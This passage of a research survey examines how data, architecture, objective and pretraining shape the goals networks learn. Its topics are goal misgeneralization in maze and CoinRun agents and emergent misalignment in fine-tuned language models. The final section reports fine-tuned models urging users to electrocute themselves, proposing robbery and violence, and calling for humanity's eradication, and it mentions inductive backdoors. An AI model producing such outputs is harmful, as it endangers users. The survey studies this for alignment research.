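*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent figures. When convolutional networks could choose among all their usual labels, they recognized the shape in only 4 percent of the old test images and the texture in 21 percent. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old images but 0.49 on a new, clearer set, where 0.5 means no preference. With the training method held fixed, Swin and CMT, two transformer designs that combine nearby patches before distant ones, were more sensitive to shape than the plain vision transformer, which is some evidence for the weak reading.

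However, each of the new images carries mainly one cue. The new test and shuffling the pieces both measure how well a network can use shape or texture when the other is missing. Neither measures which cue a network follows when both are present and point to different labels, which is the mouse's situation when the cheese is in the middle of the maze. The original images were the right kind of test for that question, but they were badly made.

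### Where different networks make the same choice

Artificial data lets researchers make rival rules fit exactly equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020; a different group from the one that wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*) used points with 50 coordinates, divided into two classes. On one coordinate, a single cut separates the classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one coordinate is enough to predict the label perfectly. The number of cuts measures how simple a rule is, independently of which rules networks prefer.

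The experiment tested which coordinates a trained network used by shuffling their values among the test examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network to chance, while shuffling all 49 banded coordinates had no effect on how it ranked the examples. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and it held for a fully connected network even with 249 banded coordinates and one simple one. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100 percent accuracy on them when the simple coordinate was absent.

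Image models gave the same result. In one dataset, much like Teney and colleagues' collages, every picture had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four well-known architectures, including ResNet-50, relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks 95.4 percent of the time when it had only the photographs.

Networks could learn the simple rule even when it was less accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple coordinate so that it predicted the label only 95 percent of the time, while the banded coordinates still predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks of six sizes kept following the simple coordinate and scored about 95 percent on new examples. Their training accuracy was between 98 and 100 percent, so they had apparently memorized most of the training examples that the simple rule got wrong.

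In these experiments, the architectures agree even where the rules that fit the data give different answers. The data determine which rule is the simple one, but both rules fit the tied datasets perfectly, so the data alone did not decide which one the networks learned. That choice came from a preference that all these networks share when trained by gradient descent. Because they share it, swapping one network for another would show no effect of architecture, even though the preference decided the outcome.

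The agreement also has limits. Teney and colleagues got networks to use the photographs in such collages by changing the activation function. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) kept the architecture fixed and trained a set of similar models together, with a penalty for responding to the same parts of the input. The models fitted the same data in different ways, but picking the right model still required information that ordinary training examples don't contain.

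### Which features a network represents most strongly

In Shah and colleagues' datasets, a network could ignore the complex features without losing accuracy. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) instead trained networks to report every feature, each through its own output. One fully connected network had to report the value of a single input and whether four other inputs contained an odd number of 1s. It learned both perfectly, but the easier feature, the single input's value, explained far more of the variation in the activity of its last hidden layer. Training the network on the harder feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In transformers that reported several features one after another, the features reported earlier generally explained more of the variation.

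Architecture could reverse a network's preference for colour over shape. Among networks that reported the colour, texture and shape of a single object, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly and ResNets represented shape most strongly, although both learned colour fastest. But when the picture contained three objects and each question had only two possible answers, the ResNets also favoured colour and texture over shape.

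The optimizer could also affect which feature a network favoured. With moderate dropout, fully connected networks trained with Adam ended up slightly favouring the hard feature, while those trained with stochastic gradient descent kept favouring the easy one. Without dropout, the networks favoured the easy feature with every optimizer.

How strongly a network represents a feature can influence which rule is learned later, though strong representation is not itself a choice of rule. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's representations, using a label that an easy and a hard feature predicted equally well. When both were good predictors, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. The first stage of training can therefore affect which of two equally predictive features the second stage relies on, even if the network learned both perfectly.

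### The case that data decide

OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web, keeps much more of its accuracy on sketches and other unusual pictures than networks trained on ImageNet do. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Alex Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the number of training images, where the images came from, the use of captions in training, the use of text at test time, and the loss function. The more diverse source of images explained most of the advantage, and the other four explained little or none. This is strong evidence that data matters, but the study didn't test architecture as a possible cause. Also, a network that is robust to unusual pictures hasn't necessarily learned the intended rule rather than another that fits the training data.

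A bolder claim is that architecture hardly matters once models are large enough. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They argue that images and texts both reflect the same world, and that the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them.

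Researchers can't directly compare the activations of two networks that have different numbers of units, so they compare which items each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it and the ten other captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all pictures.

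Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better tended to share more neighbours with vision models. Among 78 vision models with various architectures, those that performed well on many tasks were also more alike than those that performed badly.

The scores were low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got 0.135, so the two lists of ten shared 1.35 items on average. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 items.

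### Later tests of the hypothesis

Some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that several popular similarity scores rise with network width, even for unrelated representations. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

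Their correction is to shuffle which caption belongs to which picture, recalculate the score many times, and count only the part of the original score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared from measures that compare the overall layout of the representations, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

Koepke and colleagues argue that even this agreement is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to any picture are the nearest 1 percent, and the collection may contain few cars to compare with a picture of a car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose in a vision model, but captions about the same make in a language model. When they counted the nearest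 1 percent instead of the nearest ten, agreement stayed at its old level. Recent language models also did not follow the original trend, since those with better scores on reasoning tests were no more similar to DINOv2.

Models trained on the same kind of data agreed much better. For each model, Koepke and colleagues ranked all pairs of images by how far apart the model placed them, then correlated the rankings between models. The correlation between vision models from different families was about 0.82. Vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between vision models, even with captions of several hundred words. The vision model DINOv2 and the language models are all transformers, so here differences in data and training made models with broadly similar architectures agree less.

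Similarity can also come from the architecture alone. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, using a score on which 1 means identical representations up to rotation and scale. Trained models averaged 0.612, while models with random weights scored 0.864, so training had made the models less alike. A high score between two trained transformers is therefore weak evidence that their similarity comes from learning about the same world, unless it is well above the score for untrained ones.

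Other recent work supports a version of the hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share fine distinctions of meaning that match human judgments. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. JEPAs learn by matching pairs of observations, and the proof requires both observations in a pair to be of the same scene. Ordinary language models learn from parts of a single document instead, and needed 42 times as many training samples to reach the same agreement with vision models. Although JEPAs are called architectures, the difference in this comparison comes from the choice of training pairs.

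### Agreement where the rules diverge

All these scores measure agreement on ordinary inputs, and networks that agree on those can still disagree on others. Suppose two mouse networks each represent a maze by a single number, which is the distance to the cheese in one network and the distance to the corner in the other. If the cheese is in the corner of every maze, the two numbers are always equal, so each maze has the same neighbours in both networks and they get a perfect score on any sensible measure. When the cheese is elsewhere, the numbers can differ completely.

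Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs whenever there is cheese or a corner, its correlations don't determine which of them it represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measures used to support the Platonic hypothesis cannot solve it, because they also rely on correlations.

Networks with identical representations could still act on different features. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read shape and texture from AlexNet's convolutional layers. When an image's shape and texture conflicted, the classifiers identified the shape 77.9 percent of the time and the texture 65.6 percent, yet AlexNet itself mostly classified images by texture. Its later layers had discarded much of the information about shape. Lampinen and colleagues also found that, by a standard similarity score, two networks that computed the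 same pair of hard features could be less alike than either was to a network that computed only easy ones.

Defenders of convergence can reasonably reply that the mouse example depends on the cheese never moving, whereas large models learn from billions of varied items, many of which distinguish between rules that would fit a small dataset equally well. More varied data leaves less room for two models to agree on all ordinary inputs and still diverge on others. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also offers evidence beyond correlations. For each word, it identifies the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly aligned these directions between models. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to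 part of an image inside a vision-language model, the second model named a different object there. The two models therefore share something about how representations lead to outputs.

This is the best evidence that convergence extends to behaviour, but it concerns the names of objects, which training data specify very thoroughly. Where the data fit several rules equally well, the evidence is mixed. Shah and colleagues' networks all relied on the simplest feature, regardless of architecture and whether or not a designer would have wanted it. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's convolutional networks and transformers learned opposite rules from the same four strings. Those networks were small, and Huh and colleagues make their claim about large ones. But BERT was a large model for its time, and runs that differed only in their random seeds still disagreed widely on sentences with subject and object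 swapped. To test the hypothesis where it matters for goals, researchers would have to measure how similar large models of different architectures are on ordinary inputs, then check whether the most similar pairs also make the same choices on inputs where the possible rules give different answers.

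## Reinforcement-learning agents that learned an unintended goal

A network that labels images follows a rule, but it doesn't act to reach a goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a simulated world, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. If the agent skilfully crosses a maze to a place where it gets no reward, we can reasonably say it has learned the wrong goal.

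Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated reinforcement-learning agents learning an unintended goal in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. All their agents used the same kind of convolutional network, which had no memory and took the screen's pixels as input. The researchers trained the agents with PPO, a standard method that limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour.

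### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

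An agent that ignores the coin still hits it sometimes by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive, rather than a partly learned interest in coins. Langosco and colleagues used the rate at which an agent would pick up an invisible coin as their baseline. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this baseline implied, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training.

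Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and doing so in more levels reduced them further. The architecture was the same throughout, so it did not by itself decide which goal this network learned.

One agent can also contain two different unintended preferences. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. On 950 images from the game, the critic predicted much more reward near the end wall than elsewhere, whether or not the coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases. It would have stopped at the wall if it had shared the critic's preference.

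The actor and critic share their convolutional layers and learn from the same experience. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases. But the actor is trained to choose actions and the critic to predict future reward, so the difference in what they learn need not come from the few layers they don't share.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse in mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the empty corner. In other training runs, they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. Larger regions made the mouse more likely to find cheese elsewhere in the maze, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

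In another maze, the target was a yellow line in a random place. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, apparently preferring colour to shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) traced much of this preference for colour over shape to the way the network receives colour. It receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Between the gem and a green line, many preferred the line and others the gem.

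On plain black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred a red line and half a green one. An agent's preference between the two lines explained 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. So the input encoding, which is part of the architecture, made several solutions available, and the seed influenced which one an agent learned. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

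Brown and Young found the opposite tendency in their maze agents, which generalized more by shape than by colour. They attribute this to the biases of convolutional networks. But Langosco and colleagues' agents were also convolutional networks that learned mazes from pixels with PPO, so the type of network cannot be the whole explanation.

In the third task, keys and chests, the agent is rewarded for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn partly because keys offer more frequent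 feedback than chests. That explanation depends on the task and would apply to many architectures.

### Simple goals that come first

Shah and colleagues studied a tree-chopping agent whose goal changed during training. It learned without restarts in a world where trees grow back faster when more are standing. At first it moved at random, and there were usually ten trees. As it became better at chopping, its reward rose, but it kept chopping even when only one to three trees were left. Most copies of the world lost all their trees, and reward stayed near zero for a long time. The agent then learned to spare the last few trees, and eventually to chop only when there were at least seven.

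The agent encountered evidence against the goal of chopping any tree only after it had become good enough at chopping to make trees scarce. This change in its experience could explain why it learned that goal, but so could a bias towards simplicity, since "chop any tree" is a simpler policy than "chop only if there are at least seven".

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, kept the mix of starting positions fixed and used a grid without inner walls. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random square in the rest. Early in training, the agents moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later they headed for the corner, taking a path through the cheese if one was available. Finally, they went straight to the cheese.

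The researchers also estimated the learning coefficient λ, which is lower when more of weight space lies near a solution. Across 25 seeds, the estimate averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The simpler policies therefore came first, and this measure of simplicity does not depend on how anyone describes the goals in English.

They also extended Watanabe's free-energy formula to rewards by replacing loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. If a simpler policy has a learning coefficient lower by 200 and a regret higher by 0.1, a Bayesian learner prefers it for about the first 20,000 episodes. If training stopped before then, the agent would still seek the corner, even though most of the episodes had been evidence against that goal.

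The agents skipped the corner phase when they discounted later rewards less steeply and random cheese positions were common. All the agents had the same architecture, so the coefficients' ranking of the policies applies only to that network.

### A network that fits neither description

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five region, so that it was always near the corner but not always in it. They tested the network on about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate at some square.

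The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the mazes. In the rest, it went to the corner or reached neither. A statistical model using three distances predicted its choices with 82.4 percent accuracy, so they weren't random. The straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although the network receives the whole maze at once. They found mostly the same pattern in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in other regions. According to a post about the same network, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, too little training does not explain the behavior.

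Eleven of the 128 channels in one of the network's middle layers tracked the cheese's position. When Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' values with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the square where the paths separated changed in 40 percent of cases. It changed in 11 percent when the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the mouse towards a place the researchers chose.

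Critics conclude from these findings that the network learned several goals that become active in different situations, and that none of them has to maximize reward by itself. They object to a common picture of training in which reward narrows the possibilities to the goals that earn the maximum, and inductive bias then picks one of them. Here, "go to the cheese" earned the maximum, but the network didn't reliably pursue it. "Go to the corner" fell short of the maximum because the cheese was usually in some other square of the region.

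The objection counts against anyone who expected the agent to learn one of two named goals. It is weaker against the general picture, because a mixture of the two can also earn full reward. A mouse that heads for the top right and turns to the cheese when nearby would succeed in every training maze, so the reward did not favor the simpler policy "go to the cheese" over this mixed one. The general picture still holds if it allows for mixtures, but it then predicts much less, because nobody can list all the plausible mixtures beforehand.

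A more direct test of the picture is whether agents ever settle on a goal that costs them reward in training.

### Changing the training objective

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran that test in three small grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish. The third has keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also tried training with no such levels and with only such levels.

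With ordinary training on random levels, agents kept pursuing the corner or the keys until about 10 percent of levels distinguished that goal from the intended one. In the dish world, 1 percent was enough. The corner-seekers didn't switch even though they were losing some reward in training, so inductive bias does more than choose between goals that earn equal reward. We would expect this from Bayes' rule, since a strong enough prior can outweigh a slightly worse fit. The tasks used the same type of network but differed tenfold in this percentage, so the strength of the bias also depends on which goals are competing.

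The researchers then changed the objective from maximizing average reward to minimizing worst-case regret. If separating mazes are rare, a corner-seeking agent has tiny average regret, but its worst-case regret is large because an adversary choosing the mazes can pick a separating maze every time.

Minimizing worst-case regret provably rules out the failure. A policy that acts optimally in every level has zero regret whatever levels the adversary chooses, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one it meets after training. The basic proof assumes that the agent can observe which level it is in and that the adversary can choose any level. Training also requires a correct reward in the levels the adversary chooses.

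Practical methods only approximate the adversary. One stores the levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains on them repeatedly. Another, called ACCEL, also makes random edits to those levels. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese when 1 percent of the underlying levels distinguished the goals, and some did so with a smaller share. When none of the underlying levels distinguished the goals, ACCEL produced such agents only if its edits could create a level that did.

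Estimating regret was the weak point. The practical estimate compares the agent's current reward with the best it has ever earned in the same level. In the keys-and-chests world, agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in that world. When a separate algorithm calculated the best possible reward exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero.

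The methods that worked did so mostly by raising the share of separating levels in training, so the new objective changed the learned goal largely through its effect on the data.

### The comparison that is missing

| Study | Data | Objective or algorithm | Seed | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Share of random coins, size of cheese region | Fixed | Several | Fixed |
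| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Target colour, background | Fixed | 100 to 512 per setting | Fixed |
| Shah and colleagues, tree world | Changed by the agent's own actions | Fixed | Not compared | Fixed |
| Mini and colleagues | Cheese region | Fixed | Not compared | Fixed |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Share of separating levels | Average reward or worst-case regret | Several | Fixed |
| Elliott and colleagues | Share of random cheese positions | Discount rate | 14 to 25 per setting | Fixed |
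| Brown and Young | Target objects and their order | Fixed | One per training history | Fixed |

Studies of agents show that data, objective and seed can each change the goal an agent learns. No known study has trained different architectures on the same ambiguous levels and recorded which goal each one pursued, so even the weak reading, that changing only the architecture can change the goal, remains untested in agents.

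The closest work measures how agents' scores change when a game is simplified, but a lower score doesn't reveal which goal an agent is pursuing. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on simplified Atari games, such as a road-crossing game in which all the cars have stopped. Every type of agent scored worse overall on the simplified games. IMPALA, which has a more complex network than the other pixel-based agents, still stayed above human level on average. Agents that work with a list of objects had the smallest drop, about 20 percent. The researchers conclude that changing the architecture or the style of inference matters more than changing the learning algorithm. But IMPALA also uses a different algorithm, and most of the agents came pre-trained from other projects.

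In the table-tennis game Pong, the opponent's paddle lines up with the ball, so an agent can use either to decide where to move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that hiding all the pixels that don't belong to objects reduces reliance on the paddle, which is some evidence that input encoding matters. But *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes symbolic agents with the same shortcut, so an object-based encoding isn't always enough to prevent it. An agent that relies on the paddle is still trying to return the ball, so it has learned an unreliable cue rather than a different goal.

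Two other studies isolate architecture more cleanly, but they test skill rather than which goal an agent learns. *RLBenchNet* (2025) keeps PPO fixed and compares simple layered networks, recurrent networks and transformers with about the same number of weights. In *Systematic Generalisation through Task Temporal Logic and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents that differed only in their convolutional layers generalized better when the filters lined up with the tiles of the grid.

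The missing experiment would test the weak reading by training networks on the mouse's mazes, always with the cheese in the corner. Researchers would compare architectures such as a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a transformer, giving each about the same number of weights and the same pixels as input. A separate comparison would change only the input encoding. When the researchers moved the cheese, they would also need a baseline with invisible cheese, like the invisible coin in CoinRun.

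Agents trained in identical mazes can still get different data, because how they move affects what they experience, as it did for the tree-chopping agent. A second version of the experiment should therefore train every network to imitate the same recorded runs. If different architectures led to different goals in both versions, exploration could not be the only cause.

Repeating the experiment with the cheese away from its usual location in 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of training mazes would show how much of this contrary data each architecture needs before it follows the cheese. The effects of architecture and data could then be compared on the same scale.

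Brown and Young's method could add a finer measure. They fitted a model in which training on one object also raises the value of similar objects, and they estimated the similarities from the agents' choices. If shape counted four times as much as colour, for example, training on a red cross would give a blue cross 80 percent of the red cross's value and a red ring 20 percent. Fitting the model separately to each architecture would show whether the estimated similarities are specific to convolutional networks.

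Each run of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so testing five architectures with 100 seeds each would take only about 330 hours.

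## Fine-tuned language models and the influence of pretraining

The maze agents mostly started from random weights, but a language model usually goes through two stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions or does a particular job.

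A pretrained language model already has internal features for topics, tones of voice and kinds of speaker, so it may need only a small adjustment to pursue a new goal. If two models learn different goals from the same fine-tuning data, the cause may therefore be differences in their pretraining text, even if their architectures also differ.

Pretraining can change which grammatical rule a network learns. McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks from scratch on ambiguous sentences, and the networks mostly followed the linear rule. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) reports that pretrained models followed the hierarchical rule after fine-tuning on such sentences, while models without pretraining got almost none of the test sentences right. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) lists the pretrained transformers T5 and BART among the models that generalized this way.

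The amount of pretraining also affects which rule a model learns. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on sentences that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. RoBERTa tended to learn the grammatical rule only after pretraining on far more text than a person is likely to encounter. When a model still learned the superficial rule, the researchers added examples that fit only the grammatical one and measured how many it took to make the model switch.

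### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained to be safe and helpful, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

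The training data contained only coding requests, so at least two policies fit the data. The model could write insecure code when asked for code and behave well otherwise, or it could behave badly everywhere. It partly adopted the second policy.

The main control used the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared in this control. An ordinary helpful assistant could have written these responses, because the user had a legitimate reason to want insecure code. The implied purpose of the request therefore affected what GPT-4o learned from the code.

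The rate of misbehaviour depended heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 percent on a set of 48 chosen in advance. The rate also depended on the model, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but in only two of twelve open models, which came from four families and ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion weights.

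The educational control doesn't work equally well in every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent were misaligned after training on the educational version.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that all three datasets produced higher rates of misalignment than insecure code did. The rates also varied by model. *Position* (2026) puts them at under 10 percent for the team's Llama and Gemma models on the extreme-sports data.

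In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

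They found the same effect when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had.

### Why the general solution is easier to learn

A model could give bad medical advice and stay harmless on every other subject. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with general misalignment and found the general one much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). An efficient solution greatly reduces the training error with a small change in the weights, as measured by the norm of the change. A stable solution keeps working when the weights change slightly.

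Musat's theorem links small norms to short programs, where the norm is the weights' distance from zero. In fine-tuning, the relevant distance is from the pretrained weights, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

The narrow solution resembles the goal with a switch described in the discussion of "grue". If the pretrained model can already produce the answers of a harmful adviser, fine-tuning can reach the general solution just by making that behaviour more likely. For the narrow solution, the model must also learn to detect medical questions and suppress the behaviour on all others. If every training example is a medical question, nothing in the data rewards that suppression.

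Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. No schedule led to clearly less broad misalignment at a similar or lower training error. But they used only one dataset and varied only the schedule.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a way to make the behaviour spread less. They trained five models on unsafe or flattering advice in one subject and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. If p_in is the rate in the training subject and p_out the rate in another subject, their results roughly follow

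Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 16, 50 and 84 percent become about −1, 0 and 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe answers to half the medical questions would then do so on about 31 percent of the questions in the other subject. If its medical rate rose to 84 percent, the other rate would rise to 50 percent.

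Changes in learning rate, weight decay and training time mostly moved models along the same line, so the behaviour spread less only when the model also learned it less well. Training only particular layers changed the line's slope. The slope β for the spread from unsafe medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the three layers nearest the input, and 0.37 when they trained only the three nearest the output, with the same architecture and data. How broadly a model generalizes therefore also depends on which weights the developer trains.

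For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference. The behaviour was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject.

### What the model already contains

To look for the source of the broad misbehaviour, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as it processed pretraining text, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature that became more active corresponded to what they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misbehaviour, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed misbehaviour.

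Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Such stories are a plausible origin of the features, but the search doesn't show that a model pretrained without the stories would lack the features.

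Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning and whether the misbehaviour depends on it. Qwen2.5-14B processed the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in internal activity pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

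These interventions are good evidence that the model had the necessary parts beforehand, but they don't show that pretraining supplied them. Nadaf's model had already been instruction-tuned, which could have created or changed the structure. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the narrow and broad behaviours can be separated.

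*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* instead proposes that fine-tuning removes the inhibitions OpenAI had added, so the model reverts towards the text predictor it was before. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. On their two larger sets of questions, harmlessness scores for the pretrained and misaligned models correlated at about 0.3 on average. But Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became broadly misaligned only after training on bad advice, so the loss of safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

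Li, Dai and colleagues (2026; not the group that trained transformers on brackets) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question was from the centre of the training questions in the model's internal activity. The closer a question was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. For this average, they used the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, though the pattern also appeared in many other layers.

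A model told instead to act as an evil character showed no such pattern in its answers. Misalignment also dropped by an average of 52.5 percent when the same training content was written as code rather than as advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, likewise found that misalignment spread more readily to requests of the same kind, such as those for advice or summaries, than to requests on the same subject.

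This is a serious objection to the idea that the whole model turns into one evil character. It is still consistent with earlier training having an influence, because the distances that predict the misbehaviour come from representations the model had before the harmful fine-tuning.

Harmless data can cause misalignment too. *Position* reports fine-tuning a model on unusual aesthetic preferences and on crude bodily humour. Of the coherent answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 5.9 percent were misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences and 4.5 percent after training on the humour. Another group had found about the same rate, 4.0 percent, with insecure code. Such data don't obviously imply a malicious speaker, so any explanation based on personas has to allow for looser associations.

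In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described a related effect in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (a backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour). Zhang and colleagues summarize the effect as narrow behaviour in the training data generalizing to broader behaviour. According to Domingues and colleagues, the training data can include facts that are each harmless but together imply a persona.

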